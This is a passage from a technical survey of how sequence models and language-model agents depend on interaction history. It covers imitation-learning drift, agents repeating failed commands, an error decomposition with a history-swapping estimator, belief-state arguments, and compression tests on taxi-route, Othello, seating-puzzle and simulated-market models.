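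Comparing a model's results on expert records with its results on its own runs can't separate the effect of new states from the effect of new histories, because its own runs contain both. Tests that use different histories leading to the same state avoid this difficulty. Phua and colleagues make this distinction when they attribute the fault partly to what the model has learned to represent, and not only to which states it has met.

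Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the copying de Haan and colleagues described is an ordinary case of covariate shift, in which a program receives inputs distributed differently from its training data. They reason that the previous action is part of the program's input, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behavioural cloning would learn the correct response to each, so copying must come from too little data or from a model that can't represent the expert's behaviour. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models.

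They are largely right about the mechanism for transformers. The whole record is the input, so an unfamiliar history is an unfamiliar input even when the state is familiar. But the condition that the data cover every combination is very hard to meet when the input is a long record. A solver that always takes the same path will never supply the missing combinations, however many problems it solves. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a more extreme case in robot control, where copying an input reproduces part of the training target exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. It adds that each known case of causal confusion has needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

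The distinction between state and history still affects what DAgger can guarantee, because DAgger adds histories that the model itself produces to the training data. A deployed model may instead have to continue a record that a person or another model began, and that history can be new to it even if the state is not.

### Agents that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent issues commands, such as calls to a search tool or a code interpreter, and reads the replies. The software around it normally adds every command and reply to the context. The agent's past actions therefore appear word for word in its input, where they are easy to recover, which meets the second condition for copying.

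Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that when one of these commands failed, the record of the failure made six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) more likely to try it again, when it should have made them less likely. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote their most probable token, they produced the exact failed command in 19% of cases after the attempt, compared with none before it.

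To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the command without reporting success or failure. The neutral version produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm came from the command's text in the context. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help. Replacing the command's text with a generated description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

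Deleting the failed attempt altogether led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because the model then received the same input as before and produced the same output. The deletion removed a fact the agent needed. The state includes the fact that a command has already failed, just as it includes the list of tried alternatives in backtracking search, but it usually doesn't include the command's wording. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the copying effect weakened with size, so we can't infer from these figures how strongly a large model would react.

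Larger agents do face the wider problem of unfamiliar records. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix software bugs in as many as 80 turns. They found that when an agent was trained on a stronger model's work, its records drifted further from that model's records as the task went on. The drift can affect the agent's earlier text as well as the code it is working on.

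The researchers adapted DAgger by letting the weaker agent begin a task and handing it to the stronger one at a random turn. The weaker agent then trained only on the stronger one's part of the successful runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way fixed 14% more bugs, in relative terms, than one trained on the stronger agent's complete runs. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the relative gain was 13%. The researchers also had to filter out runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files twenty times in a row. Some of these runs ended in a correct fix, but training on them reinforced the repetition.

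### Four sources of error

Phua and colleagues give a formula that separates history dependence from other reasons for a wrong prediction. It applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solver should backtrack. Let

- S be the state, and D the description of it in the current part of the input;
- H be the earlier history;
- Y be 1 if backtracking is right and 0 if continuing is right;
- p be the model's probability of backtracking, which may depend on both D and H.

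Let η_S and η_D be the true probabilities that backtracking is right given S and given D, and let p̄ be the model's average prediction across all the histories that occur with the same description. With E for the average over all cases, the mean squared error is

E[(Y − p)²] = E[Var(Y | S)] + E[(η_S − η_D)²] + E[(η_D − p̄)²] + E[Var(p | D)].

The first term is irreducible error, which remains even for someone who knows the state exactly. The second is aliasing, the error that arises when different states look the same because the description leaves out relevant facts. The third is approximation error, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the best answer the description allows. The last is entanglement, the variance of the model's answer across histories that share a description.

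The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that the history adds no information about the right answer once the state is known, which is true by definition if the tester has defined the state correctly. The second is that the history adds no such information once the *description* is known, which is a stronger assumption because a description may omit a fact that the history contains.

To derive the formula, write the error as a sum of four steps:

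Y − p = (Y − η_S) + (η_S − η_D) + (η_D − p̄) + (p̄ − p).

Squaring the sum gives the four terms plus the products of different steps. Each product averages to zero. For example, (p̄ − p) averages to zero for any fixed description, so its product with (η_D − p̄), which depends only on the description, does too. The product of (η_S − η_D) and (p̄ − p) is the one that needs the second assumption. If the history helps to reveal which state lies behind the description, this product doesn't vanish and the formula gains a fifth term,

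−2 E[(η_DH − η_D)(p − p̄)],

where η_DH is the true probability given both the description and the history.

A model might predict 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, where the two histories are equally likely and share a description. In the first column below, both histories lead to the same state, and backtracking is always right. In the second, they lead to different states that the description does not distinguish, and backtracking is right only after the history that produces the 0.9 prediction.

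| Term | Same state | Different states, same description |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0 | 0 |
| Aliasing | 0 | 0.25 |
| Approximation error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entanglement | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fifth term | 0 | −0.40 |
| Mean squared error | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The predictions and the entanglement are the same in both columns. In the first column the entanglement is entirely error, but in the second the model uses the history to recover a missing fact and is nearly always right.

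Phua and colleagues checked the second assumption on their puzzles by training a linear classifier to predict the correct action. It was right 81.6% of the time using features of the state description alone, and 83.0% when they added features of the history. The small gain suggests that the assumption is close to true, though a linear classifier would miss more complicated ways the history could help.

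### Measuring entanglement by swapping histories

Nobody can compute the variance over all possible histories directly, but a tester can estimate it from pairs. Keep the description D fixed and draw a second history H′ independently, with the same probabilities as the first. Let p and p′ be the model's predictions after H and H′. Phua and colleagues prove that

E[Var(p | D)] = ½ E[(p − p′)²].

The proof is short. For a fixed description, p and p′ are independent and have the same mean p̄ and the same variance v. Expanding the square gives

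E[(p − p′)² | D] = E[(p − p̄)² | D] + E[(p′ − p̄)² | D] − 2 E[(p − p̄)(p′ − p̄) | D] = v + v − 0 = 2v.

The last product is zero because the two predictions are independent. Averaging over descriptions and dividing by two gives the result. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model or the correct prediction, so a tester can measure entanglement without knowing it.

In the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and each prediction is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. An independent redraw gives the same history half the time, with a squared disagreement of 0, and the other history half the time, with a squared disagreement of 0.8² = 0.64. The average squared disagreement is 0.32, and half of that is 0.16, which equals the variance.

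The redraw must be allowed to return the original history. A tester who always swapped in the other history would get an average of 0.64 and an entanglement of 0.32, twice the true value. With m equally likely histories, excluding the original multiplies the estimate by m/(m − 1). The error is only about 1% for a hundred histories, but it matters when a tester has found just two or three for each state.

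Measured entanglement also depends on which histories are likely. If each state in the training data comes with a single history, the variance over that data is zero for any model, even one that ignores the state. The same model can have high entanglement when another solver, a person or the model itself supplies the histories. This restates the section's first argument, that training penalises entanglement only over the histories that the data contain for each state.

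### When the facts are scattered through the record

A model may also fail because the facts it needs are spread over a long record. Phua and colleagues studied this with transformers that learned to list the nodes of a tree in the order a search visits them. In breadth-first search, which visits the tree level by level, the record contains a queue of nodes to visit, and the next step follows from its most recent entry. In depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before returning, the model must determine whether it has visited all the children of the current node. A plain record mentions those children in many places.

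Transformers took much longer to learn the depth-first order. The researchers then used trees with one root and k children, so deciding whether the visit was complete required exactly k facts. If a model retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability r^k. For r = 0.99, that probability is 96% with 4 children, 53% with 64, and 28% with 128. Listing the visited children again at each step puts all the facts in one place, and the models were nearly perfect for every k with that format.

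The measurements support the general idea more than they support the exponential formula. With 64 children, models that read the plain record reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They needed about 20 passes through the training data to reach 99%, while models that read the repeated lists needed fewer than 10. If r^64 is 0.999, the formula predicts 99.8% accuracy for 128 children. But with 128 children, even models with extra memory tokens were fully correct only 1.6% of the time. Such an abrupt failure looks more like models never learning the right procedure than like many small, independent retrieval errors.

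Phua and colleagues count scattered facts as aliasing, but the term does not fit this experiment exactly. The plain record contains the visited children in the history but not in the current description, so the history adds information and the second assumption fails. Hiding the history from a model that uses this record would remove both the model's entanglement and the facts it needs. The repeated lists avoid this problem, but with 64 children they lengthen the record from 455 tokens to 7,402.

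## The view that history is evidence worth using

A tester's description of a state can leave out facts that affect what should come next. If the history contains evidence about those facts, a model that ignores that evidence will predict worse than it could. On this view, an answer that changes with the history may be correct.

Interaction history can show, for example, what a user wants when the current state doesn't. Suppose an assistant adds a joke to a letter and the user deletes it. The draft is now identical to one that never had a joke, but only its history shows that this user doesn't want jokes.

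History may also help a model predict people's behaviour. A model trained on human chess games learns what a person is likely to play, which isn't always the best move. The same position arises after 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 and 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3, but the players who reach it by each route may not be quite the same group and may favour different second moves. If so, the most accurate prediction of Black's next move depends on the order of the opening moves, even though that order hardly ever changes which move is best.

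### Learning how a device works

*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take images and text can operate simulated household devices without a manual. At each step, the model gets a picture of the device and an instruction, then chooses a point to press, turn or pull. Hidden rules determine what each part does. The simulator's reply shows whether the action succeeded, the model operated a real control in the wrong way, or there was nothing to operate at that point.

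A failed attempt usually leaves the device looking as it did before, but it gives the model a reason to try something else. Across about 1,500 tasks, one study varied how many earlier turns the model could read.

| Earlier turns in the context | Success, Gemini-3-Flash | Success, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Vision-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.61% | 13.24% |
| 1 | 42.47% | 17.19% |
| 3 | 48.70% | 18.66% |
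| 10 | 51.10% | 18.19% |
| All | 55.04% | 16.30% |

A single earlier turn accounts for about 60% of Gemini's total gain. The researchers define the current observation to include the reply to the last action but not the action itself, and a model can do little with a reply without knowing what the reply refers to. On the full benchmark, Gemini completed 62.86% of sub-tasks but only 12.94% in the fewest possible steps, so it seems to have learned most devices by trial and error.

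Doubao did best with three turns of history. Zheng and colleagues suggest that early failures and irrelevant views distract weaker models. But Doubao scored only 2.4 percentage points lower with the full history than with three turns, a difference that could be partly chance, and it still did better than with no history.

The history clearly contained useful facts that the picture lacked. But the experiment compared only transcripts of different lengths, so it does not show whether a short note of what the model had tried and what happened would have worked as well.

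### Frames that look alike

In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that watch a robot and estimate its progress on a task from 0 to 100. In one task, the robot presses the same button eight times. The frames just before each press look almost the same, so a model can count the earlier presses only by using the history. If every press counts equally, progress is 0 before the first press and 87.5 before the eighth. A model that can't tell these frames apart has to give them all the same value, and even the best such value is wrong by 25 points on average.

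The researchers chose 24 tasks in which the current frame isn't enough. A model may have to count repetitions, recall which mat a block came from, or recall whether the robot has completed the earlier steps of a fixed sequence. The five models they ran had average errors between 15.6 and 31.0 points when given only the general instruction, and between 3.4 and 6.7 when given an instruction for the current step that supplied the missing fact.

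The missing fact doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the researchers also placed each step at its true position on the scale. When each estimate started from where the model ended the previous step instead, one model's error fell only from 17.95 to 16.70, but another's still fell from 15.59 to 4.66.

Even models that read or retrieved from the entire history made large errors without the added instruction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has to interpret the history for the current task and moment, not just have access to it. Their results support the claim that the past contains necessary evidence, but give little reason to expect a model with the full record to use it well.

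### One reply, two hidden worlds

Sometimes even the full history doesn't reveal the state. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that required changing something, such as a booking or an order. The first time an agent tried the key operation, the reply didn't make clear whether it had worked. The operation had succeeded in one version of the task and failed in the other.

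When that reply arrives, the same steps have produced the same text in both versions. The agent should therefore have the same belief state (the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states) and take the same action, which is normally to check the outcome. If the operation is a refund and a tester replaces the history with a description that omits the attempt, the agent might pay the customer twice. If the description includes the true outcome, the agent gets information it couldn't have had. A fair description has to say that the agent requested a refund and that the outcome is unknown.

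The agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had worked and 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In matching runs with ordinary replies, they completed 70 of 180. The ambiguous reply occurred in 310 runs, and in 235 of those the agent neither successfully checked the affected record nor successfully repeated a related operation. Zhu and colleagues made these breakdowns after collecting the data, but the gap is large. Although the evidence for uncertainty was in their context, most agents apparently carried on as if the operation had worked, which leads to the right result only when it has.

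### When the network can't distinguish two options

History can help even when the input contains the full state, if the network can't make all the necessary distinctions. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) studies programs that build objects such as graphs piece by piece, aiming to produce each finished object with a chosen probability. The standard version chooses the next piece based only on the current object.

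Da Silva and colleagues give an example in which a common type of network can't distinguish between two edges that the program could add next. The network must therefore choose them equally often, even if the target requires one nine times as often as the other. They prove that adding a record of when each node gained its edges lets the program match any target in this example. The program can then respond differently to the same graph reached by different routes, so it is history-dependent, but it still produces the right objects. The proof concerns a limited type of network and doesn't show that transformers need such a record.

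### What discarding the history can cost

Phua and colleagues prove two results about the value of history. As before, let Y be 1 if backtracking is right and 0 if it isn't, D the description of the state, and H the history. The conditional mutual information I(Y; H | D) is the average amount by which learning H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D.

The first result concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct answer. The best predictor without the history has a higher average log loss than the best predictor with it, and the difference is exactly

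I(Y; H | D).

The best predictor gives the true probabilities, so its average log loss equals the uncertainty that remains. The mutual information is, by definition, the uncertainty without the history minus the uncertainty with it.

The second result limits the loss of accuracy on yes-or-no questions to at most

√(I(Y; H | D) / 2),

with I measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To see why, let p be the true probability of "yes" given D, and q the true probability given both D and H. The best guess from D alone is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and moving from p to q changes that by at most |q − p|. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the average of |q − p| to √(I/2).

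In both examples below, two histories are equally likely.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" from the description | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after each history | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.7 |
| Increase in log loss without history, I | 0.368 nats | 0.032 nats |
| Largest accuracy loss the bound allows | 42.9 points | 12.7 points |
| Actual accuracy loss | 40 points | 0 points |

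In example A, the best guess is right 50% of the time without the history and 90% with it, so the bound is close to the true loss. In example B, "yes" is the best guess after either history, so the history makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't change the answer. A tester who counted only correct answers would miss that improvement.

Both results describe the best possible predictors. A real model may do worse with the history than without it if it has learned to use the wrong parts.

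Phua and colleagues found that adding features of the history raised a linear classifier's accuracy on their search puzzles only from 81.6% to 83.0%. But a linear classifier can only add up weighted features, so it can miss information in their combinations. Suppose backtracking is right exactly when two yes-or-no features of the history differ, and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither feature alone, nor any weighted sum of the two, helps estimate the probability that backtracking is right. Yet the two features together determine the answer, so I is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

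The small gain therefore can't rule out nonlinear dependence. For these puzzles, better evidence comes from the small network that solves nearly all of them from the facts of the state alone.

### Same belief, same action

The cases above show that a description of the visible situation may not be enough, but not that a model should respond to every difference between histories. When part of the state is hidden, the right comparison is between histories that support the same belief, such as "left, right" and "right, left" in the key example. If the agent's goal is also the same in both, it has no reason to act differently.

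The rule rests on a classical result about decisions under uncertainty. If an agent knows how the environment behaves, at least one optimal way of acting depends on the history only through the belief state. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) states that every optimal way of acting must have this property. That is too strong, because an agent can use its history to choose between two equally good actions and lose nothing. A switch between equally good actions in a test is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a switch to a worse one.

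### What the Belief-State Engine paper proves

Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that language-model agents break the rule. They set four conditions for an agent that keeps an internal summary of its history:

1. The agent can update the summary from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation.
2. Histories with the same summary give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the next observation.
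3. The summary is itself a probability distribution over the hidden states.
4. The agent's action probabilities depend on the history only through the summary.

One theorem is that, under these conditions, histories with the same summary lead to the same action probabilities, which mostly restates the fourth condition. A more useful theorem is that the best expected reward achievable from a history equals the best achievable from the belief it supports. An agent that knows the belief exactly can therefore discard the rest of the record without lowering the expected reward it can achieve.

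Their engine is a separate program that computes the belief by Bayes' rule and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. They prove that this combination meets all four conditions. Meeting them guarantees consistency but not good decisions, since a model that chose the same poor action for every belief would also meet them.

The claim that ordinary agents fail rests on two observations, not on one of the theorems. First, histories that support the same belief can be different texts, and a language model's output generally changes with its input. Second, an ordinary agent doesn't explicitly carry a probability distribution from one step to the next, so the model has to work out the belief from the raw record each time. These observations make failure plausible, but training could still teach a model to treat such histories alike. Some of the small transformers described earlier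 had no separate engine, yet their beliefs could be read from their activations.

### What it measures

The experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the Tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. Each attempt to listen costs 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one reading has an expected reward of

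0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

After two matching readings, the probability of choosing correctly is about 0.97 and the expected reward is about +6.7, so collecting evidence is worthwhile.

With the engine, the model opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that read only the latest observation and an agent that kept its belief in its own words each did so in 32. Both opened a door without listening again. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test an agent that reads the growing record of its actions and observations, but they ran only two of the six planned comparison methods, and that agent wasn't among them. The results suggest that explicit probabilities help, but they can't show that a full transcript does harm.

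The researchers also looked for pairs of different histories that support the same belief. They found none in the Tiger episodes and 24 in a simulated attack on a computer network. For each pair, they measured how much the agent's action probabilities differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.693 (no overlap).

| What the agent reads | Median difference | Middle half of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
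| Latest observation only | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Exact belief from the engine | 0 | 0 to 0.229 |
| Its own belief in words | 0.043 | 0 to 0.693 |

These figures are weak evidence. The engine is supposed to produce the same prompt whenever the belief is the same, so the fairly large differences in the second row should be sampling noise. The most consistent agent ignored nearly all of its evidence, much like the Connect-4 "model" with its fixed probabilities.

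Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing agents with full transcripts. In some runs, the agent had the final information from the start, while in others it began with one outdated item and was explicitly corrected when it first used that item. Both kinds of run had the same final requirements. In 52 of 360 pairs, only the run without the correction succeeded, and in 20, only the run with it did. Each condition ran once per model and task, so chance explains some of these differences, but chance alone should produce about as many in each direction. The agents therefore seem to have handled the corrected history less well, although the comparison covers whole runs and can't isolate how an agent responds to one belief state.

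### When a test of equal states is fair

A test that compares predictions after two state-equivalent histories is fair if the history adds no information about the correct answer for someone who already knows the state S. In symbols,

I(Y; H | S) = 0,

where Y is now whatever the tester wants the model to predict. If the tester matches histories by a written description D, the same must hold with D in place of S. When part of the state is hidden, the description must therefore determine the belief state as far as it affects Y. That can include evidence about the user's wishes, failed attempts and operations whose outcome is unknown.

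In a small artificial problem such as Tiger, a tester can calculate the beliefs and check the condition exactly. In other problems, the tester can train two flexible predictors of the correct answer, one with the history and one without, and compare their log losses on new cases. If the history clearly improves the predictions, the description omits something. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the description is complete, since the predictor may have missed a complicated pattern.

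A test can still be useful if the condition is only nearly true, because √(I/2) also limits how far the history should move a yes-or-no probability on average. If I(Y; H | D) is 0.0002 nats, that limit is one percentage point. In that case, if changing the history typically moves a model's probability of backtracking by 40 points, the model is responding mostly to information irrelevant to the right answer.

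## Testing whether equal states produce equal continuations

The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. When a tester can write down the whole state, as on a street map or in a simple simulated market, the test gives the clearest evidence of whether the model predicts from the state or from the history.

Vafa and colleagues introduced this test in their study of Manhattan taxi routes and found that models with nearly perfect next-turn predictions often fail it.

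### From equivalence classes to scores

Myhill and Nerode's definition of equivalence depends on which continuations are valid. A language model gives every token some probability, so a tester must first decide which continuations count as accepted. Vafa and colleagues say that a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, which they set to 0.01. Their compression test works as follows:

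1. Choose a state at random and find two histories that lead to it.
2. Let the model write 30 continuations after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above ε.
3. Compute the probabilities of the same tokens when the continuations follow the second history.
4. Fail the pair if any of those probabilities is not above ε.

The compression score is the average pass rate, from 0 to 1.

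A model can pass this test by ignoring its input, so a distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. Suppose a driver can go east from either of two intersections, but can then go north only after starting from the first. "East, north" is a distinguishing continuation because it is possible from only one of the intersections, whereas "east" alone is possible from both. Distinction recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that actually separate the states. The Connect-4 "model" has a recall of 0 because it ignores the history.

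### Taxi routes and detours

Each taxi sequence gives a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The state is the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. To find two histories for a state, they walked backwards at random from the intersection twice, taking the same number of turns each time.

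| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model nearly always told different states apart, but it failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the disagreements appeared further along the route.

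The test was harder for the other two models in one respect. Random walks seldom follow the shortest route between their start and end points, so these histories probably differed from the training data, even though the researchers kept only routes in which the model gave every turn a probability of at least 1%.

Detours also produce unfamiliar histories. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the shortest-route model completed 69% of its trips without an illegal turn. At 10%, it completed only 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% when they replaced half the turns and 74% when they replaced three quarters. When the replacement was always the legal turn the model ranked lowest, those figures fell to 93% and 51%. A detour can change both the history and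 the state, so these results alone don't show that the history caused the failures. The random-walk model also had the better compression scores.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two Othello models. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, compared with 0.00 and 0.27 for the model trained on championship games. The random-game model's scores fit the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its predictions. Championship games probably include fewer cases in which different move orders lead to the same board, so training on them penalises order-dependent predictions less.

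The score of 0.00 probably exaggerates the championship model's problem. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a chess model trained on strong games can't easily distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, and that an accurate model of expert play should give both a low probability. But detours also showed a real weakness. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model finished only 66% of games without an illegal move, and when they replaced 10%, it finished only 5%. The random-game model finished at least 96%, even when they replaced half of the moves.

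The third set of tests used language models trained on ordinary text. Each puzzle seated three people in three seats and gave clues such as "B is two seats away from C". The state is the set of arrangements that the clues still allow. The researchers wrote two lists of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked the models whether each of up to five further statements could be true. The models could reason in writing before answering.

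GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. A model failed a pair if its verdicts differed in any of five comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in about 73% of them, because 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. A model that made independent mistakes on 16% of statements would score about the same, so the result may partly reflect general unreliability on these questions. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

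### How the threshold affects the score

A pair fails if a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, but passes if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, as Vafa and colleagues' checks on the random-walk model show.

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
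| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the model fails at every threshold because no threshold gives perfect scores in both columns. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the model passes 79% of compression tests and still separates nearly all different states, a much better result than the one they highlight. The two shortest-route models don't exceed a recall of 0.34 at any threshold, so their failure doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

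Failing a pair for one bad token also makes scores hard to interpret. If continuations average 50 turns, 30 of them contain 1,500 tokens. A model that produced a bad token about once in 2,200 tokens would then fail half of its pairs, assuming that these errors are independent. A score of 0.5 could come from rare errors across all states or from complete disagreement in half of them.

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking only at a model's most probable move. In their chess test, an opponent plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the model ranked highest, and in 97% when the opponent played the moves most likely to lead to an illegal reply. All 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, made such errors. In most of them, unlike in Othello-GPT,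 the board that a probe could read had no causal role in choosing moves. But the test doesn't compare different histories of the same position, so it can't establish whether the errors come from the history or the position.

### Why the random-walk taxi model fails

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied to the taxi study in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to an intersection next to its destination, the model chose the correct final turn in 93% of 200 trials, up from 0% without the edit. The model tracked the taxi's position by reading its own record of the last few intersections rather than recalculating the position from all the moves.

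The model stores thousands of intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the representation of the wrong intersection can become active and lead to an illegal turn.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the correct shared intersection was readable at the end of both routes. They then took 60 pairs of 12-turn routes and changed only the destination.

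| Distance to destination, in turns | Compression | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 17 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 62 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 83 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 85 | 9.18 |

The last two rows have very different scores even though their continuations are almost the same length, so the difference isn't explained by longer continuations having more chances to fail. The model probably did worse on trips unlike those in its training data, where random walks typically start only about nine turns from their destination. The original test chose intersections and destinations from the whole city, so its trips were often much longer than that. On short trips, the model treated equal states almost perfectly alike.

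Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model fails this test because it has trouble tracking its position during a difficult trip, not because it represents the two routes as ending in different places. This is good evidence against the claim that the model has no coherent map. But its predictions still depended on history, since it accepted some continuations after one route and rejected them after another to the same place. The position was readable and the model used it, but it did not fully determine the predictions. Adding a stronger signal for the correct position after every turn raised the score from 0.524 to 0.691, but about three pairs in ten still failed.

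A high score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.404 because it accepted the same invalid continuations after both histories, even though only 1.8% of the trips it generated stayed on real streets. The shortest-route models do have poor maps. Researchers could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections from their activations, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model.

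Scores from different implementations may not be comparable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a compression score of 0.71 for a model with an added training objective, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.556 using the original test code. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports gains from changing the training objective.

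### A market in which the past is irrelevant

*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) applied the compression test to a simulated market. A limit order book lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. Traders can add an offer, withdraw one, or trade immediately against the best offers available. The main simulation has three prices, at most five shares at each price and orders of one or two shares, which gives 756 possible states.

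In every state, all the events that the rules allow are equally likely. The process therefore has the Markov property, so any effect of earlier events on a model's forecast is an error.

Each training sequence contains a starting state, a goal state and the events that lead from one to the other. The lengths are chosen at random so that, apart from a cap, the number of events so far gives no information about how many remain. Chen and Glasserman trained three transformers with 86.4 million parameters: one on 500,000 shortest sequences, one on 10 million random sequences averaging 20 events, and one on 10 million averaging 50. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gave qualitatively similar results.

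To get histories for a state s, they ran the market backwards. Let π(s) be the long-run share of time the market spends in s, and μ(a | s) the probability of event a in that state. By Bayes' rule, the previous state was s′ and the event was a with probability

π(s′) · μ(a | s′) / π(s),

provided that a leads from s′ to s. Repeating this step produces a complete history, and starting again from s produces another. These histories have the same statistics as the random training data. The researchers also drew the goals by running the market forwards, so the random-sequence models did not face unusually distant goals like those in the taxi test.

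When the models were asked to reach a goal, 95.5% to 99.4% of the sequences they generated were valid from beginning to end. The models trained on random sequences found shortest routes 84% to 91% of the time, although at most 10.4% of their training sequences were shortest routes. Yet the compression scores were only 42.0% to 61.1%.

For comparison, the researchers built a baseline that looks up the current state and predicts each event with the frequency at which it followed that state in training. Its compression score was 99.9%, which was almost guaranteed because the baseline has no access to the history. Its forecasts were within about 0.01 of the true probabilities on the distance measure explained below, so the training data contained enough information to learn the correct forecasts, at least for a method that receives the state directly. Only 0.7% of the baseline's generated sequences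 were valid, because it does not use the goal.

### Measuring how far forecasts move

Compression treats a continuation as either accepted or rejected, which hides most differences in probability. Chen and Glasserman therefore measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two forecasts. This equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one forecast into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts with no overlap.

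Their kernel-level distance compares the model's forecast with the true probabilities. Their history-level distance compares the forecast after one history with the average forecast over several histories that end in the same state:

½ Σ_a |Q(a | h_i) − Q̄(a)|.

Here, a is a possible sequence of the next H events, Q(a | h_i) is the model's probability for that sequence after history h_i, and Q̄(a) is the average of these probabilities over the sampled histories. The researchers averaged each forecast over 32 possible goals before calculating this quantity. Like entanglement, it measures how widely predictions for a given state spread around their mean, but it uses absolute differences instead of squares.

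In one example, five shares are for sale at the top price, nobody is offering anything at the middle price, and someone wants to buy two shares at the bottom price. The rules allow 18 events, so each should have a probability of about 0.056. Two histories lead to this state, and both end with the same event.

| Next event | After first history | After second history |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to buy two shares at the middle price | 0.278 | 0.002 |
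| Offer to sell two shares at the bottom price | 0.056 | 0.313 |
| Sell two shares at once | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Withdraw the offer to buy two shares | 0.028 | 0.199 |

Each of the last three events empties the bottom price level. The model assigns them a combined probability of 13% after the first history and 75% after the second, but the correct figure is 17% after both histories.

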